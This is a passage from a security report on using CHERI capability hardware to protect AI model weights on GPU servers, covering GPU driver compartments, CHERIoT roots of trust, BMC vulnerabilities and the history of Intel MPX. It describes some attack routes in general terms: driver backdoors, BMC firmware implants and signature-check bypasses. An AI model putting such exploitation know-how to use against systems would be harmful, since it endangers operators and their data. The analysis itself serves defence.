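The kernel takes part only in the first step. Yan and colleagues explain that the driver writes to the doorbell directly to avoid a system call for each submission.

If a bug makes the length 65 MB and another staging buffer follows the first, the GPU also reads 1 MB of the second, because its page tables allow access to every page that the process has registered. On a CHERI host, the loader's capability would cover exactly 64 MB, but its bounds disappear in the third step because the commands contain only numbers. A recompiled user-mode driver could check the length against those bounds before writing the commands, but the closed driver receives only an address, so it cannot.

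An attacker who controls the process doesn't need the driver to submit commands to the GPU. Yan and colleagues measured the speed of GPU copies by programming the copy engines directly, without CUDA. CHERI could limit this access because the queue and the doorbell are both memory. If the request parser ran in a compartment without capabilities to them, an attacker who took it over could not submit commands to the GPU. This would require the user-mode driver, which holds the queue and doorbell, to run in a different compartment from the parser.

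### Running the closed library beside CHERI code

#### A translation layer

Keeping the closed library requires code to convert pointers and structures between the library and its pure-capability callers. gVisor, a Google sandbox for running untrusted programs, contains a similar converter, which intercepts a program's `ioctl()` calls to NVIDIA's kernel driver, rewrites any pointers inside the structures and passes the calls on.

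gVisor's *GPU Support* describes the upkeep. NVIDIA can change the layout of these structures in any release, so gVisor needs separate rules for each driver version and accepts only exact version matches. It supports a limited set of commands, which the developers found by running many GPU workloads. A CHERI converter could work instead at the level of CUDA's public functions, which change less because applications depend on them, but there are many more of these than one server uses.

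A converter doesn't make the closed code safer. gVisor passes supported commands through to NVIDIA's driver, so a flaw in how the driver handles one of them remains exploitable. gVisor also doesn't check the buffers that the GPU reads and writes. A converter at the system-call boundary couldn't check them fully, because the copy in the example makes no system call.

#### A compartment for the library

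The operator could run the closed library as hybrid code in a compartment of the server's process. The compartment's default data capability would cover only the library's own memory, the command queues and the staging buffers. An over-read in the library could then leak weights from a staging buffer, but not a key stored elsewhere in the process.

The library controls the GPU's queues, so malicious code in it could also order the GPU to copy any page in the GPU's page tables into the library's own region. The default data capability would not prevent this because it does not apply to the GPU. The kernel module would therefore have to limit registration to the staging buffers.

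Current compartments may also fail on the CPU side. In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) found four ways for malicious code to get around the two systems' compartments, and concluded that simple bugs and attacks were enough to do this.

This workaround also needs a binary built for the host's processor. NVIDIA supplies CUDA for x86 and Arm hosts, so a CHERI server with a RISC-V processor would have no library to put in the compartment.

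#### A separate process or virtual machine

*Augmenting Operating Systems With the GPU* (2013) describes a similar obstacle to using a GPU from the Linux kernel. The kernel could not call NVIDIA's closed libraries, so a helper process ran them and took requests from a queue in shared memory. The kernel and the helper also shared the data buffers, which saved a copy.

A GPU host could put its request parser in a pure-capability process and leave PyTorch, CUDA and the weights in an ordinary one. An attacker who took over the parser would need another flaw, in how the ordinary process handles the parser's messages, to reach the weights. However, the split does not depend on CHERI, and the process that holds the weights would get no bounds checks. The operator could shrink that process by moving PyTorch to the CHERI side, but every CUDA call would then have to cross between processes.

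A virtual machine makes the same split on a larger scale, with an ordinary Linux system and its GPU drivers as the guest. NVIDIA proposed 29 Linux patches to let several virtual machines share a GPU (Larabel, 2024, *NVIDIA Publishes Open-Source Linux Driver Code For GPU Virtualization "vGPU" Support*). Virtualization protects the host and other customers from a compromised guest, but it does not protect the weights from an attacker inside the guest that runs the model.

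#### An open stack

AMD publishes the source of its GPU kernel driver and of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, so another organisation could recompile both for CHERI. Nobody appears to have published such a port. AMD's firmware is a binary, as NVIDIA's is. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* also describes a similar way for processes to submit work without a system call. A port would therefore add bounds checks to the user-mode driver, but the commands it sends to the GPU would still contain plain numbers rather than capabilities.

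An operator would also have to move its models and GPU programs from NVIDIA to AMD hardware. Operators would rarely do that for CHERI alone, though one that already uses AMD GPUs could start with the port.

NVIDIA engineers are also working on nova-core, an open kernel driver written in Rust. In April, Fernandes (2026), in *gpu*, proposed a nova-core patch that would add an interface for reading and writing GPU memory from the CPU. Rust would prevent many memory errors in the kernel without any change to the processor, but nova-core does not replace the separate user-mode driver.

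### Panfrost: a GPU driver outside the kernel

Morello boards contain a small Arm Mali GPU, and its open-source driver, Panfrost, let the Cambridge team try CHERI compartments on a real GPU stack. In *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) moved most of the driver out of the CheriBSD kernel.

A pure-capability kernel does not confine a malicious driver. When a program calls the driver, the driver's code can follow valid capabilities to the record of that program's user account. A two-line backdoor could then change the user to the administrator. This does not violate the monotonicity theorem, because the record was reachable from the start.

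#### What moved and what stayed

The new driver runs as a process and receives the requests that programs used to make through `ioctl()`. Three parts stay in the kernel:

- Code that writes the GPU's page tables. An attacker who controlled it could map any memory into the GPU and copy it out, so the operating system's vendor would have to check this code.
- A small interpreter for the urgent part of interrupt handling. CHERI bounds the memory that the interpreter can reach to the GPU's control registers.
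- A shared framework that connects GPU drivers to the rest of the kernel.

The driver process also holds a CHERI capability that covers most of the control registers but excludes those that set the location of the page tables. An ordinary processor can grant or refuse access only to whole pages, so it could not allow access to one register and block another on the same page.

The kernel now contains more code than before, with 4,511 lines across three parts compared with 3,209 in the original driver. However, only the 822 lines for page tables are specific to this GPU, and other drivers could share the rest. The tradeoff looks better for a large driver, and Metzger and colleagues mention one Linux GPU driver with more than three million lines.

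#### The cost in speed

The team built two versions. In the first, the driver is an ordinary process with its own address space. In the second, the driver and the programs that use it share an address space, and capabilities isolate them from each other. The second design lets programs pass a capability that points to a message instead of copying the message, and switching between processes has less overhead.

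| Slowdown against the kernel driver | Ordinary process | CHERI shared address space |
|---|---|---|
| General computation, average | 7.9% | 6% |
| General computation, worst | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics, average | 5.5% | 5% |
| Graphics, worst | 12.6% | 11.2% |

Most of the security gain comes from moving the driver, which is also possible on an ordinary processor. In this test, using CHERI to share an address space removed about a quarter of the average slowdown for general computation and a tenth for graphics.

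The slowdown depends on how often a program submits jobs to the GPU. If it submits *s* jobs and each submission takes *t* extra time, the total delay is about *s* × *t*, unless the CPU can prepare the next submission while the GPU is busy. If *t* is 0.05 milliseconds, a program that submits 1,000 short jobs one after another in a second loses 50 milliseconds, or 5%, while one that submits ten long jobs in a second loses 0.05%.

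The result does not transfer directly to NVIDIA GPUs, because Panfrost handles every submission, whereas NVIDIA's kernel modules mainly handle set-up and memory mapping. Moving those modules out of the kernel might therefore slow inference less than these figures suggest. Isolating NVIDIA's user-mode driver would be more like the Panfrost case, because every submission passes through that driver.

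#### Limits of the experiment

The version of CheriBSD with shared address spaces had no use-after-free protection. Processes that share an address space could also misdirect each other's speculative execution. Metzger and colleagues propose an extra processor register to prevent this, but they could not add it to a finished chip, so they simulated its overhead.

The team also ran into the problem of closed binaries. Programs in the shared address space had to be pure-capability code, but the more complex benchmarks relied on libraries with no pure-capability version. They therefore recorded those benchmarks' graphics commands on an Intel machine and replayed them on Morello. This was enough to measure the driver, but a production server has to run the real program.

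Without the manufacturer's documentation, the team also had to guess which Mali control registers were safe to hand over. NVIDIA would know which registers are safe on its own chips. An early NVIDIA GPU, the cited example of a risky design, had several indirect routes to its registers and video memory, so blocking the direct route could leave another open.

The experiment protects the kernel, not the data on the GPU. The new driver process manages the buffers that programs use, and the framework lets it map GPU buffers into its own memory. On an inference host, an attacker who took over this process could presumably read the weights from those buffers without compromising the kernel.

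The work took several years as part of CAPcelerate, a £1.2 million project on capabilities for accelerators that also built the GPU core in CHERI-SIMT. The team had a first version running on Linux in February 2022 and a CHERI version on Morello a year later, and published the full results in October 2025. That time included research as well as coding, so a second driver should take less time.

### CUDA on RISC-V

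NVIDIA has not announced a CHERI version of CUDA. Its work on CUDA for RISC-V hosts is the closest guide to what it would want before starting one.

NVIDIA announced in 2016 that it would use RISC-V for the small control processors inside its GPUs, and it shipped a billion such cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Supporting RISC-V server CPUs is separate work that requires NVIDIA to port software including drivers, development tools and numerous libraries, according to xpu.pub's *Cuda Comes to RISC-V Hosts, Not Devices* (2025).

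In RISC-V International's interview *NVIDIA on RVA23* (2025), NVIDIA's Frans Sijstermans said his team had considered the port in 2022. It would not have gone ahead without RVA23, a standard set of processor features that RISC-V International ratified in late 2024. NVIDIA announced the port in July 2025 without a release date. Sijstermans asked hardware makers to build server-class boards, because testing on simulated hardware added a lot of work.

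ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists NVIDIA's requirements for a RISC-V host, which include RVA23, standard server firmware, hardware that keeps CPU caches consistent with what devices write, and direct transfers between GPUs. About its own products, NVIDIA said only that it "has plans for RISC-V in its platforms".

NVIDIA will start to port CUDA to a processor family with almost no servers if a stable standard exists and someone is likely to build the hardware. CHERI meets neither condition for servers yet, because the RISC-V profile RVA23 does not include it and nobody sells a server-class CHERI processor.

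A CHERI port would also take more work than a RISC-V port. Pointers on RISC-V have 64 bits, as on x86 and Arm, so CUDA's structures can keep their layouts. On CHERI, NVIDIA would have to find the places in its libraries where code stores a pointer as an integer, and maintain a second layout for every structure that contains a pointer.

CUDA's RISC-V port could still help CHERI indirectly. Once it is available, a CHERI RISC-V server whose processor supports hybrid code could run the existing binary, without recompiling it for CHERI, in a compartment or separate process.

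### Google and Amazon

Google designs its own AI accelerators (TPUs) and writes their drivers and runtimes, as Amazon does for its Trainium chips. Either company could recompile that software for CHERI without waiting for a supplier, and could decide which of an accelerator's control registers were safe to expose. Google has shown interest in CHERI, since it helped fund the Panfrost work and is among the leaders of the RISC-V CHERI standard.

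Google and Amazon own the drivers for their own accelerators, but their Axion and Graviton server CPUs use cores licensed from Arm. To use CHERI, they would need Arm to add capabilities to those cores or would have to design their own. Both companies also run many NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies connect their own CPUs to its GPUs, and NVIDIA lists Amazon Web Services as a partner. According to ServeTheHome, a CPU connected this way must meet all of CUDA's requirements, so an Amazon CHERI processor connected to NVIDIA GPUs would still depend on NVIDIA's binaries.

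Cloud customers add another difficulty because they bring their own compiled programs. Google could avoid most of these problems on the servers that run its Gemini models on TPUs, where it controls the model, the inference software, the driver and the accelerator. It would still have to port a very large body of code and could not deploy the result until it had a CHERI server processor.

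## CHERIoT microcontrollers for server management and roots of trust

The only CHERI chips close to commercial sale are microcontrollers, small processors that usually run one fixed program. A GPU server contains several small computers besides its CPUs and GPUs. Two of them, the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the root of trust, influence what software the host runs. Manufacturers build each one's firmware for a particular chip, so NVIDIA's closed libraries are no obstacle to using CHERI there.

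### What the BMC and the root of trust control

Datacenter administrators usually manage a server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), over a separate network. They can switch the power, update firmware, watch the console and boot the server from a disk image on another computer. The BMC has its own operating system, which keeps running while the host is off.

When a server powers up, its root of trust checks the firmware's signature before the firmware runs. The root of trust also holds a private key that identifies the server, and it can use this key to sign a record of the software the server started. Another computer can check that record before sending the server secrets such as the key to encrypted weight files.

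An operator who suspects a break-in normally wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system. This doesn't change the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC), which is stored in a separate flash chip. An attacker who has altered that firmware can start the server from a different disk image or tamper with the host's own firmware. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described a firmware implant in the BMCs of HPE servers. It wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates, while showing administrators that the updates had succeeded.

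An attacker who controls the root of trust can do more harm, because they can approve altered firmware and sign a false record of it. The first code the chip runs is usually in read-only memory, so nobody can patch it after manufacture.

### Three recent BMC flaws

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software, which many server makers use in their BMCs. An attacker could bypass the BMC's login by sending a web request with a false header that made it appear to come from inside the server. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. CHERI would not have stopped the attack, because the flaw is an authentication error.

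CVE-2024-36435 is a stack buffer overflow in Supermicro's BMC firmware. Anyone who could reach the management interface could trigger it without logging in, and might then run code on the BMC. Enforcing bounds on that buffer would have stopped the overflow.

In a third case, the security company Binarly reported in September 2025 that an attacker with administrator access to some Supermicro BMCs could install malicious firmware that still passed the signature check. The check took its list of regions to verify from the firmware image, so the attacker could supply a different list. One version of the attack also got past the BMC's root of trust. CHERI would not necessarily have stopped the attack, because every memory access in the check could have been valid.

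Small security processors have memory errors too. In his conference slides *CHERIoT*, Norton (2023) lists roots of trust and AMD's secure processor, which starts before the CPU's main cores, among the microcontrollers that need better protection. His example is CVE-2021-26354, which AMD attributes to insufficient bounds checking. He says firmware for these microcontrollers is usually written in C or assembly language, and some of it never receives updates.

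### Use-after-free protection in the processor

CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for 32-bit RISC-V microcontrollers. Microsoft released the hardware and software as open source in February 2023, according to *First steps in CHERIoT security research* (2023). Each capability takes 64 bits plus a validity tag. CHERIoT has no hybrid mode or virtual memory hardware, so only capabilities separate one part of the program from another. Embedded software developers already expect to recompile everything for a new chip, according to a talk published by InfoQ, so CHERIoT's designers did not have to support old binaries.

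They could therefore change the processor and the operating system together. Amar, Chisnall and colleagues (2023), in *CHERIoT*, describe how this produces stronger protection against use-after-free than CheriBSD has. Each 8 bytes of heap memory has one "revocation bit" in a separate memory that the processor can read quickly. Suppose a management program frees a message buffer while a logging routine still has a pointer to it:

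1. The allocator sets the revocation bits for the buffer and fills the buffer with zeros.
2. When the logging routine loads its old capability from memory into a register, the processor looks up the revocation bit for the capability's lower bound. The bit is set, so the processor clears the capability's tag, and using it causes an exception.
3. A hardware unit called the revoker scans memory whenever the program isn't using the memory connection, and clears the tags of other capabilities to freed buffers.
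4. After a complete scan, the allocator can clear the bits and reuse the buffer.

Looking up only a capability's lower bound is enough because monotonicity keeps that bound inside the original buffer, except in zero-length capabilities, which give access to nothing. The check in the second step does not cover copies already in registers, so the allocator makes sure that registers are cleared or reloaded before the call that frees the buffer returns.

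The old pointer therefore fails at once, as under PICASSO, and not only after the next sweep, as under Cornucopia.

The revocation scheme depends on small memories. Its revocation bits take up 1/64 of the heap, or 4 KB for a 256 KB heap but 16 GB for a 1 TB heap, which is far too much to keep in fast memory beside a processor. Scanning 1 MB takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a 250 MHz chip. At that rate, scanning 1 TB would take about 26 minutes, although a server's memory is much faster.

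### An operating system that developers can audit

Amar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHERIoT RTOS*, describe the operating system. Developers divide the firmware into compartments when they build it, and each compartment can reach only its own code and data, the objects that callers pass to it and a fixed list of imports. The system relies on four trusted parts:

| Part | Size | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
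|---|---|---|
| Loader | 1,900 lines of C++ | Everything, but it runs only at start-up and is then erased |
| Switcher | 355 instructions | Read and change the running threads' registers and stacks |
| Allocator | 3,100 lines | Read and change the heap |
| Scheduler | 1,600 lines | Stop threads from running |

No part of the system that remains after start-up can access all of memory, whereas a Linux kernel can, and it has tens of millions of lines of source code.

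A caller can also restrict what another compartment does with a pointer. For example, a root of trust that passes a firmware header to a parsing compartment can mark the capability so that the parser cannot change anything reachable through it or keep access to any of it after the call ends. Morello already had the restriction on changes. Earlier CHERI versions of RISC-V did not, so a read-only capability protected the header itself but not the data that the header pointed to.

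The tool that assembles the firmware writes a report of every compartment's imports, including the other compartments it calls and the hardware devices it can reach. A company could require that only the signing compartment can reach the identity key, and refuse to release firmware that breaks this rule. An auditor can check this from the report without the source code of every component.

Amar and colleagues apply this to the 2024 attack on the compression library liblzma, where someone gained the project's trust and planted a backdoor that targeted remote logins on Linux. If a compression library in a CHERIoT system started to use the network, the report would show a new entry for it. This is a realistic way to catch a component planted in a root of trust, and a state may well try to plant one. But the report covers only what a compartment can reach, so it would not reveal a mistake like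 the one in Supermicro's signature check.

### Cost and speed

Amar, Chisnall and colleagues estimated the size and power of a CHERIoT version of Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core, at 300 MHz.

| Version of the core | Logic gates | Power, milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic core | 26,988 | 1.44 |
| With standard protection for 16 memory regions | 55,905 | 2.16 |
| With capabilities and the revocation check | 58,431 | 2.58 |
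| With the hardware revoker as well | 61,422 | 2.73 |

The complete CHERIoT core is more than twice the size of the basic one, but only about 10% larger than a core with ordinary region protection. Even so, it should take up well under 10% of a cheap chip. Amar and colleagues consider the model behind the power figures unreliable and think it overstates the increase in power.

On CoreMark, a small processor benchmark, the CHERIoT version of Ibex was about 21% slower than the basic core. A larger test core, with a memory connection wide enough to load a whole capability at once, was about 6% slower. Ibex needs two loads for each capability because its designers chose a narrow connection to save space. Both tests used a compiler with known faults that slowed the code.

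A call between compartments takes 209 cycles on average, or 452 if the system has to erase 256 bytes of stack, compared with 6 for an ordinary function call. A root of trust that made 1,000 of the 209-cycle calls at start-up would take less than a millisecond longer to start at 250 MHz, so speed is unlikely to decide whether anyone uses CHERIoT in this role.

In a full test, Amar and colleagues ran an application with 13 compartments, an encrypted network connection and a JavaScript interpreter in 243 KB of memory. They then crashed the network compartment with a malformed packet. It restarted in 0.27 seconds without rebooting the whole chip, and the application reconnected to its server about 12 seconds later. An attacker who can repeatedly trigger the bug can still keep the compartment restarting.

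The best evidence that CHERIoT can be used in a root of trust is a port of the reference software for trusted platform modules, chips that hold keys and record what software a computer has started. The reference software has 60,000 lines of C. It needed a patch of fewer than ten lines to run on RISC-V, and one annotation to isolate it from the code that handles input and output.

The designers of CHERIoT did all of this work, and the 2025 paper has three authors from SCI Semiconductor, which is commercialising CHERIoT. The designers mention an adversarial review by an experienced red team, but the published security evaluation is mostly reasoning about attacks. They also assume that the hardware has no bugs or timing leaks and exclude physical attacks. Those are serious omissions for a root of trust that has to withstand attacks by a state. In Schreyer's emulated attacks on a different CHERI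 machine, one flipped bit in the record of freed memory was enough to defeat revocation.

### Products as of late 2026

The core's certificate, CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT* (2026), cites two formal verification efforts. One, by Melham's group, showed that Microsoft's design for the core, CHERIoT-Ibex, matches its specification. The other, VeriCHERI, showed that a version without caches cannot break the capability rules. In a version with caches, timing can leak data. The core skips all capability checks in debug mode, which an external debugger can switch on. Under the certificate, chip makers are therefore expected to disable that mode permanently.

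CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* announced version 1.0 of the specification in November 2025. The instruction set had not changed since December 2024, so chip makers had a fixed design to build. A later version should align with the RISC-V standard.

SCI Semiconductor, a British company co-founded by David Chisnall, one of CHERIoT's designers, is building ICENI microcontrollers around the Ibex design. They have arrived later than planned. SCI was aiming for first silicon in 2024, according to a conference poster by CHERIoT Platform (2023). In October 2024, eeNews Europe's *First CHERI RISC-V embedded chip and Early Access Programme* (2024) reported that the chips would be available in 2025, and lowRISC (2025), which maintains Ibex, repeated that date in April 2025. The first batch appeared on a development board in March 2026, running at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT Platform's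 *ICENI on a development board* (2026), which was written by an SCI co-founder.

Tech.eu reports that SCI has since raised £5 million to increase production, and that it has orders of more than £2 million and government contracts of £7.7 million. These are the company's own figures, and they suggest that commercial demand is still small. *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026), a trade notice from November 2026, still described SCI as "developing" the chips.

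| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CHERIoT 1.0 specification | Published | Public document |
| CHERIoT-Ibex core design | Published and certified | Certificate of March 2026 |
| ICENI chips | First batch made, orders taken | SCI's statements |
| ICENI in volume | Planned for 2026, not confirmed | SCI's statements |
| Root-of-trust design with CHERIoT | Available as an option | lowRISC |
| CHERIoT in a named Microsoft product | Not confirmed | None found |

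SCI Semiconductor (2026) overstates the evidence when it claims that ICENI "eliminates this entire class" of memory-safety vulnerabilities. The chip stops the invalid memory access, but the bug remains and can still cause a crash. Tech.eu applies the familiar 70% figure to cyberattacks rather than to vulnerabilities. SCI Semiconductor (2026) lists critical infrastructure, industrial automation, aerospace, medicine and cars as applications for ICENI, but not datacenters.

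Microsoft has invested in the core for years without naming a product that contains it. In 2023 it was "considering" the core for its own products. The next year it began working with lowRISC to bring the design to production quality (lowRISC, 2024). It kept control of the core when the rest of the project moved to a shared organisation (CHERIoT Platform, 2024). The CHERI Research Centre lists a Microsoft post from May 2026, *CHERIoT-Ibex: Closing the door on memory safety vulnerabilities with hardware-enforced protection*, as an account of Microsoft's use of CHERI. The March certificate covers a processor design for others to build into chips and mentions no Microsoft server or device.

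CHERIoT could reach servers more directly through OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. lowRISC writes that CHERIoT is now a supported option in the newest version, Earl Grey 2. A manufacturer would still have to enable CHERIoT and compile its firmware for it.

### Which parts CHERIoT could replace

CHERIoT suits a root of trust, which is already a microcontroller, runs a small amount of code from one manufacturer and spends most of its time waiting. The main alternative is to write the firmware in Rust, which prevents many of the same errors as CHERIoT. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, does this on an ordinary RISC-V core. Amar and colleagues argue that Rust is designed to stop mistakes, and that a malicious component can exploit faults in the Rust compiler to break the language's rules. For a defender worried about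 planted code, CHERIoT's compartments are therefore worth having even if all the firmware is in Rust.

BMCs are a much worse fit. The ASPEED AST2600, a common BMC chip, has two Arm Cortex-A7 cores, can use up to 2 GB of memory and normally runs Linux with a web server, a remote console and interfaces for datacenter management software. CHERIoT-Ibex supports only one core and has no virtual memory, which ordinary Linux requires. The research system had 256 KB of memory. To replace the BMC with a CHERIoT chip, a manufacturer would have to rewrite most of the BMC's functions or give some up.

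It could instead leave Linux on the BMC and use a CHERIoT chip as the root of trust that checks the BMC's firmware. That would not have prevented any of the three BMC flaws above, because two were in software on the BMC itself and the third was a logic error in the signature check. With a correct check, though, an attacker who broke into the BMC could not make altered firmware survive a restart.

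Stopping the overflow in Supermicro's firmware would require a larger CHERI processor that runs pure-capability Linux. The BMC may be an easier place to start than the GPU host, because one manufacturer builds nearly all of the BMC's software, the BMC doesn't need CUDA, and a 20% slowdown would matter little. No such BMC chip is on sale, and the Linux port would first have to become complete enough for production use.

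### The effect on weights in host memory

CHERIoT checks only the memory accesses of its own core. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the inference server or the GPU driver can use the host's CPU to read the weights from the page cache, and even a perfectly secure root of trust would not prevent this. It also would not protect the weights from an attacker who logs in to the BMC with a stolen password and boots the server from another disk image, unless the root of trust releases the key to the weight files only to known systems.

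The main benefit for the weights is that the storage system can refuse to send the decryption key to a server without a valid signed boot record, so an attacker who changes the boot software gets only encrypted files. The scheme fails if the attacker can run code on the root of trust and sign a false record, so preventing memory errors there protects every server that depends on these records. The records also make reinstalling a host more useful, because the operator can check that the new system started from the intended firmware. Weights already in memory when an attacker breaks in remain exposed until the server restarts.

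The case for a CHERIoT-sized core would be stronger inside the accelerator. Under the draft SL5 plan, weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, so the GPU's security firmware would help control access to the decryption key. A memory error in that firmware could expose the weights even if the host never held a readable copy. Only the accelerator's manufacturer could put a CHERI core there, and no manufacturer appears to have announced one.

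## Intel MPX and the protections vendors ship instead

Nobody sells a server processor with CHERI, but Intel once sold ordinary processors with bounds checks in hardware. It announced Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in 2013 and included them in Skylake processors from late 2015. Buyers got MPX whether or not they wanted it, so its history is close to a natural experiment on what software developers do once the hardware is in place. By 2020, both Linux and GCC, the compiler that most Linux distributions use, had dropped it.

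### How MPX stored bounds

*Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest independent study of MPX. MPX kept pointers at 64 bits and added four registers, each able to hold the lower and upper bounds of one pointer. The compiler inserted instructions before a load or store to compare the address with those bounds. For the 4,096-byte request buffer in the earlier example, an access to address 104,096 would have caused an exception, as on CHERI.

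A real program uses far more than four pointers, so MPX kept the remaining bounds in tables in memory. The processor found a pointer's entry from the address at which the program had stored the pointer. Suppose the inference server keeps its pointer to the request buffer at address 200,000. When it loads the pointer again, it also has to load the bounds:

1. The processor takes bits 20 to 47 of the address 200,000 as a position in a "bounds directory", here position 0, and reads the location of a bounds table there.
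2. It takes bits 3 to 19 as a position in that table, here 25,000.
3. It reads the 32-byte entry at that position, which holds the two bounds and a copy of the pointer.
4. If the copy matches the pointer that the program has loaded, the bounds apply. Otherwise the processor assumes that code without MPX has changed the pointer, and lets it reach any address.

Each lookup adds two memory reads in different places, and MPX had no dedicated cache for them. The tables are also large. Every 8-byte slot that could hold a pointer has a 32-byte entry, so a table for 1 MB of memory takes 4 MB. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel(R) Memory Protection Extensions (MPX)* gives the same worst case, in which the tables could fill as much as 80% of a system's memory.

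### Threads and unprotected code

MPX loaded a pointer and its bounds with separate instructions, so another thread could run between them. Oleksenko and colleagues wrote a program in which one thread keeps switching the pointers in an array between two neighbouring objects while another thread uses them. The second thread could load a pointer to one object and then the bounds of the other. With both compilers that supported MPX, GCC and Intel's own, correct versions of the program sometimes crashed and faulty versions sometimes passed the check. None of the multithreaded programs in their benchmarks failed this way, but an attacker could try to cause the race.

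Code that had not been recompiled left a bigger gap in protection. Intel wanted old libraries to keep working, so MPX set no limits on pointers that came from them. The video encoder x264, for example, gets all its heap memory through a library function that the MPX tools did not cover, so none of its heap pointers had limits and MPX gave it almost no protection.

Oleksenko and colleagues found the same problem in the web server nginx. When they sent it a request that exploits a known stack overflow, MPX missed the attack because the overflow happened in the C library, which was compiled without MPX. A stricter setting kept a pointer's bounds when unprotected code handled the pointer, but with it, 89% of the test programs built with GCC and 76% of those built with Intel's compiler failed, usually because the bounds were out of date.

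### What MPX cost and what it caught

| Test | Intel's compiler | GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Run time, average of the benchmark programs | About +50% | About +150% |
| Memory, average | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| nginx, share of normal throughput | 89.5% | 86% |
| Memcached (in-memory cache), share of normal throughput | About half | About half |
| Memcached, memory | 4.8 times | 4.8 times |

The Apache web server kept about 95% of its throughput with MPX, but the network connection was the limit in that test, so the figure is little help in judging MPX's overhead. Apache's memory use rose from 9.4 MB to 120 MB. MPX's special hardware gave it no speed advantage over AddressSanitizer, which works purely in software. AddressSanitizer was about as fast as MPX with Intel's compiler and faster than MPX with GCC.

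MPX had a faster mode that checked only writes and slowed programs by an average of 18% to 30%. That mode would be a poor choice for a host with model weights, because it would not catch over-reads such as Heartbleed.

Oleksenko and colleagues tested MPX with RIPE, a program that attacks itself through buffer overflows. When they compiled RIPE with GCC without MPX, 64 attacks succeeded. Full MPX protection stopped all 64, but GCC's default MPX settings let 41 through. MPX also detected Heartbleed in Apache, but only if the attacker asked for more than 32 KB, because OpenSSL takes memory in 32 KB blocks and divides them up itself, and MPX checked only the bounds of the whole block.

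### Removal

Compiler support was thin from the start. According to *Simplex* (2020), the compiler Clang never did more than recognise the MPX instructions. The rest of the support disappeared as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | GCC 9.1 drops MPX, and Intel lists MPX as removed |
| July 2019 | Removal from Linux begins |
| Early 2020 | Linux 5.6 completes the removal |
| 2022 | The GNU C library drops it in version 2.35 |
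| June 2024 | An Intel engineer submits a patch to delete it from the debugger GDB |

The GDB patch, *gdb, gdbserver, python, testsuite* (Schimpe, 2024), deletes about 2,500 lines from 41 files. Intel engineer Dave Hansen explained the Linux removal in *x86* (Hansen, 2019). He wrote that MPX needed recompiled applications, that GCC was about to stop compiling them, and that the industry had never widely adopted MPX. Linux was the only mainstream operating system with broad MPX support. He thought the benefit of keeping the code no longer justified the work of maintaining it.

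### MPX and CHERI compared

| | MPX | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the bounds | Four registers, then tables in the program's own memory | Inside the 128-bit pointer |
| Loading a pointer and its bounds | Separate instructions | One instruction |
| Attacker overwrites a stored pointer | The bounds no longer match, so the pointer may have no limits | The tag clears, so the pointer stops working |
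| Pointer from old code | No limits | Limits of the default data capability, which is empty in pure-capability programs |
| Use-after-free | No protection | Protection with revocation |
| Same program on older processors | Runs without checks | Pure-capability code does not run |
| Who pays | Anyone who runs a program compiled for MPX | Chip makers, maintainers of compilers and kernels, and anyone who runs pure-capability code |

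The way MPX handles overwritten pointers matters most for security. To keep old code working, MPX let unknown pointers through. An attacker who corrupted a pointer in unprotected code could therefore remove its bounds. The program also had to be able to write to the bounds tables, because asking the kernel to do it each time would have been too slow. An attacker who could write to any address could presumably change the bounds as well.

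CHERI keeps the bounds with the pointer, so it avoids MPX's slow lookups, race between threads and silent loss of bounds. Most programs measured so far slow down much less under CHERI than MPX's average, though programs with many pointers, such as QuickJS on Morello, can slow down more than that.

CHERI shares the weaknesses that Hansen named. Programs need recompiling, a compiler team has to maintain the support, and the protection depends on kernel developers, who may see few people using it. The Linux port for CHERI changes more than 4,000 files, so it would be much harder to maintain than MPX was. Old libraries also worked alongside MPX code without changes, but a pure-capability process cannot load them. *Descriptor-Based Object-Aware Memory Systems* (Tong, 2025), a survey of memory-protection hardware, calls CHERI's incompatibility with existing binary interfaces a persistent problem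 without a definitive solution.

Some C code causes problems for both MPX and CHERI. Between 8% and 13% of the programs that Oleksenko and colleagues tested needed substantial changes to run correctly under MPX, for example because they used a pointer to one field of a structure to reach the other fields. MPX narrowed bounds to a single field by default, whereas CHERI makes that narrowing optional. OpenSSL's blocks would cause the same trouble on CHERI as other memory pools do.

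Intel sold processors with MPX for more than three years before GCC dropped support, and few developers used it. This weakens the argument that CHERI's main problem is a lack of chips. But MPX was slow, incomplete and poorly supported, so its failure does not show whether customers would have adopted a bounds check that worked well.

### Memory tagging

Processor makers have since turned to memory tagging, which needs neither larger pointers nor tables of bounds. Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit label and stores a matching label in unused top bits of the pointer. If the allocator labels the request buffer 5 and the neighbouring key 9, a read at address 104,096 through the buffer's pointer fails because the labels don't match.

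The allocator can always give neighbouring objects different labels, so tagging reliably stops an over-read that runs straight off the end of a buffer. With only 16 labels, however, objects further apart must share them. Tong gives the example of three arrays in a row, the first and third with the same label. An access from the first into the second fails, but one that skips to the third succeeds. A stale pointer to freed memory also works again if the new object there gets the old label.

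The idea is older than Arm's version. According to *Cryptographic Least Privilege Enforcement*, SPARC processors also had 4-bit labels, each covering 64 bytes, and suffered from the same collisions.

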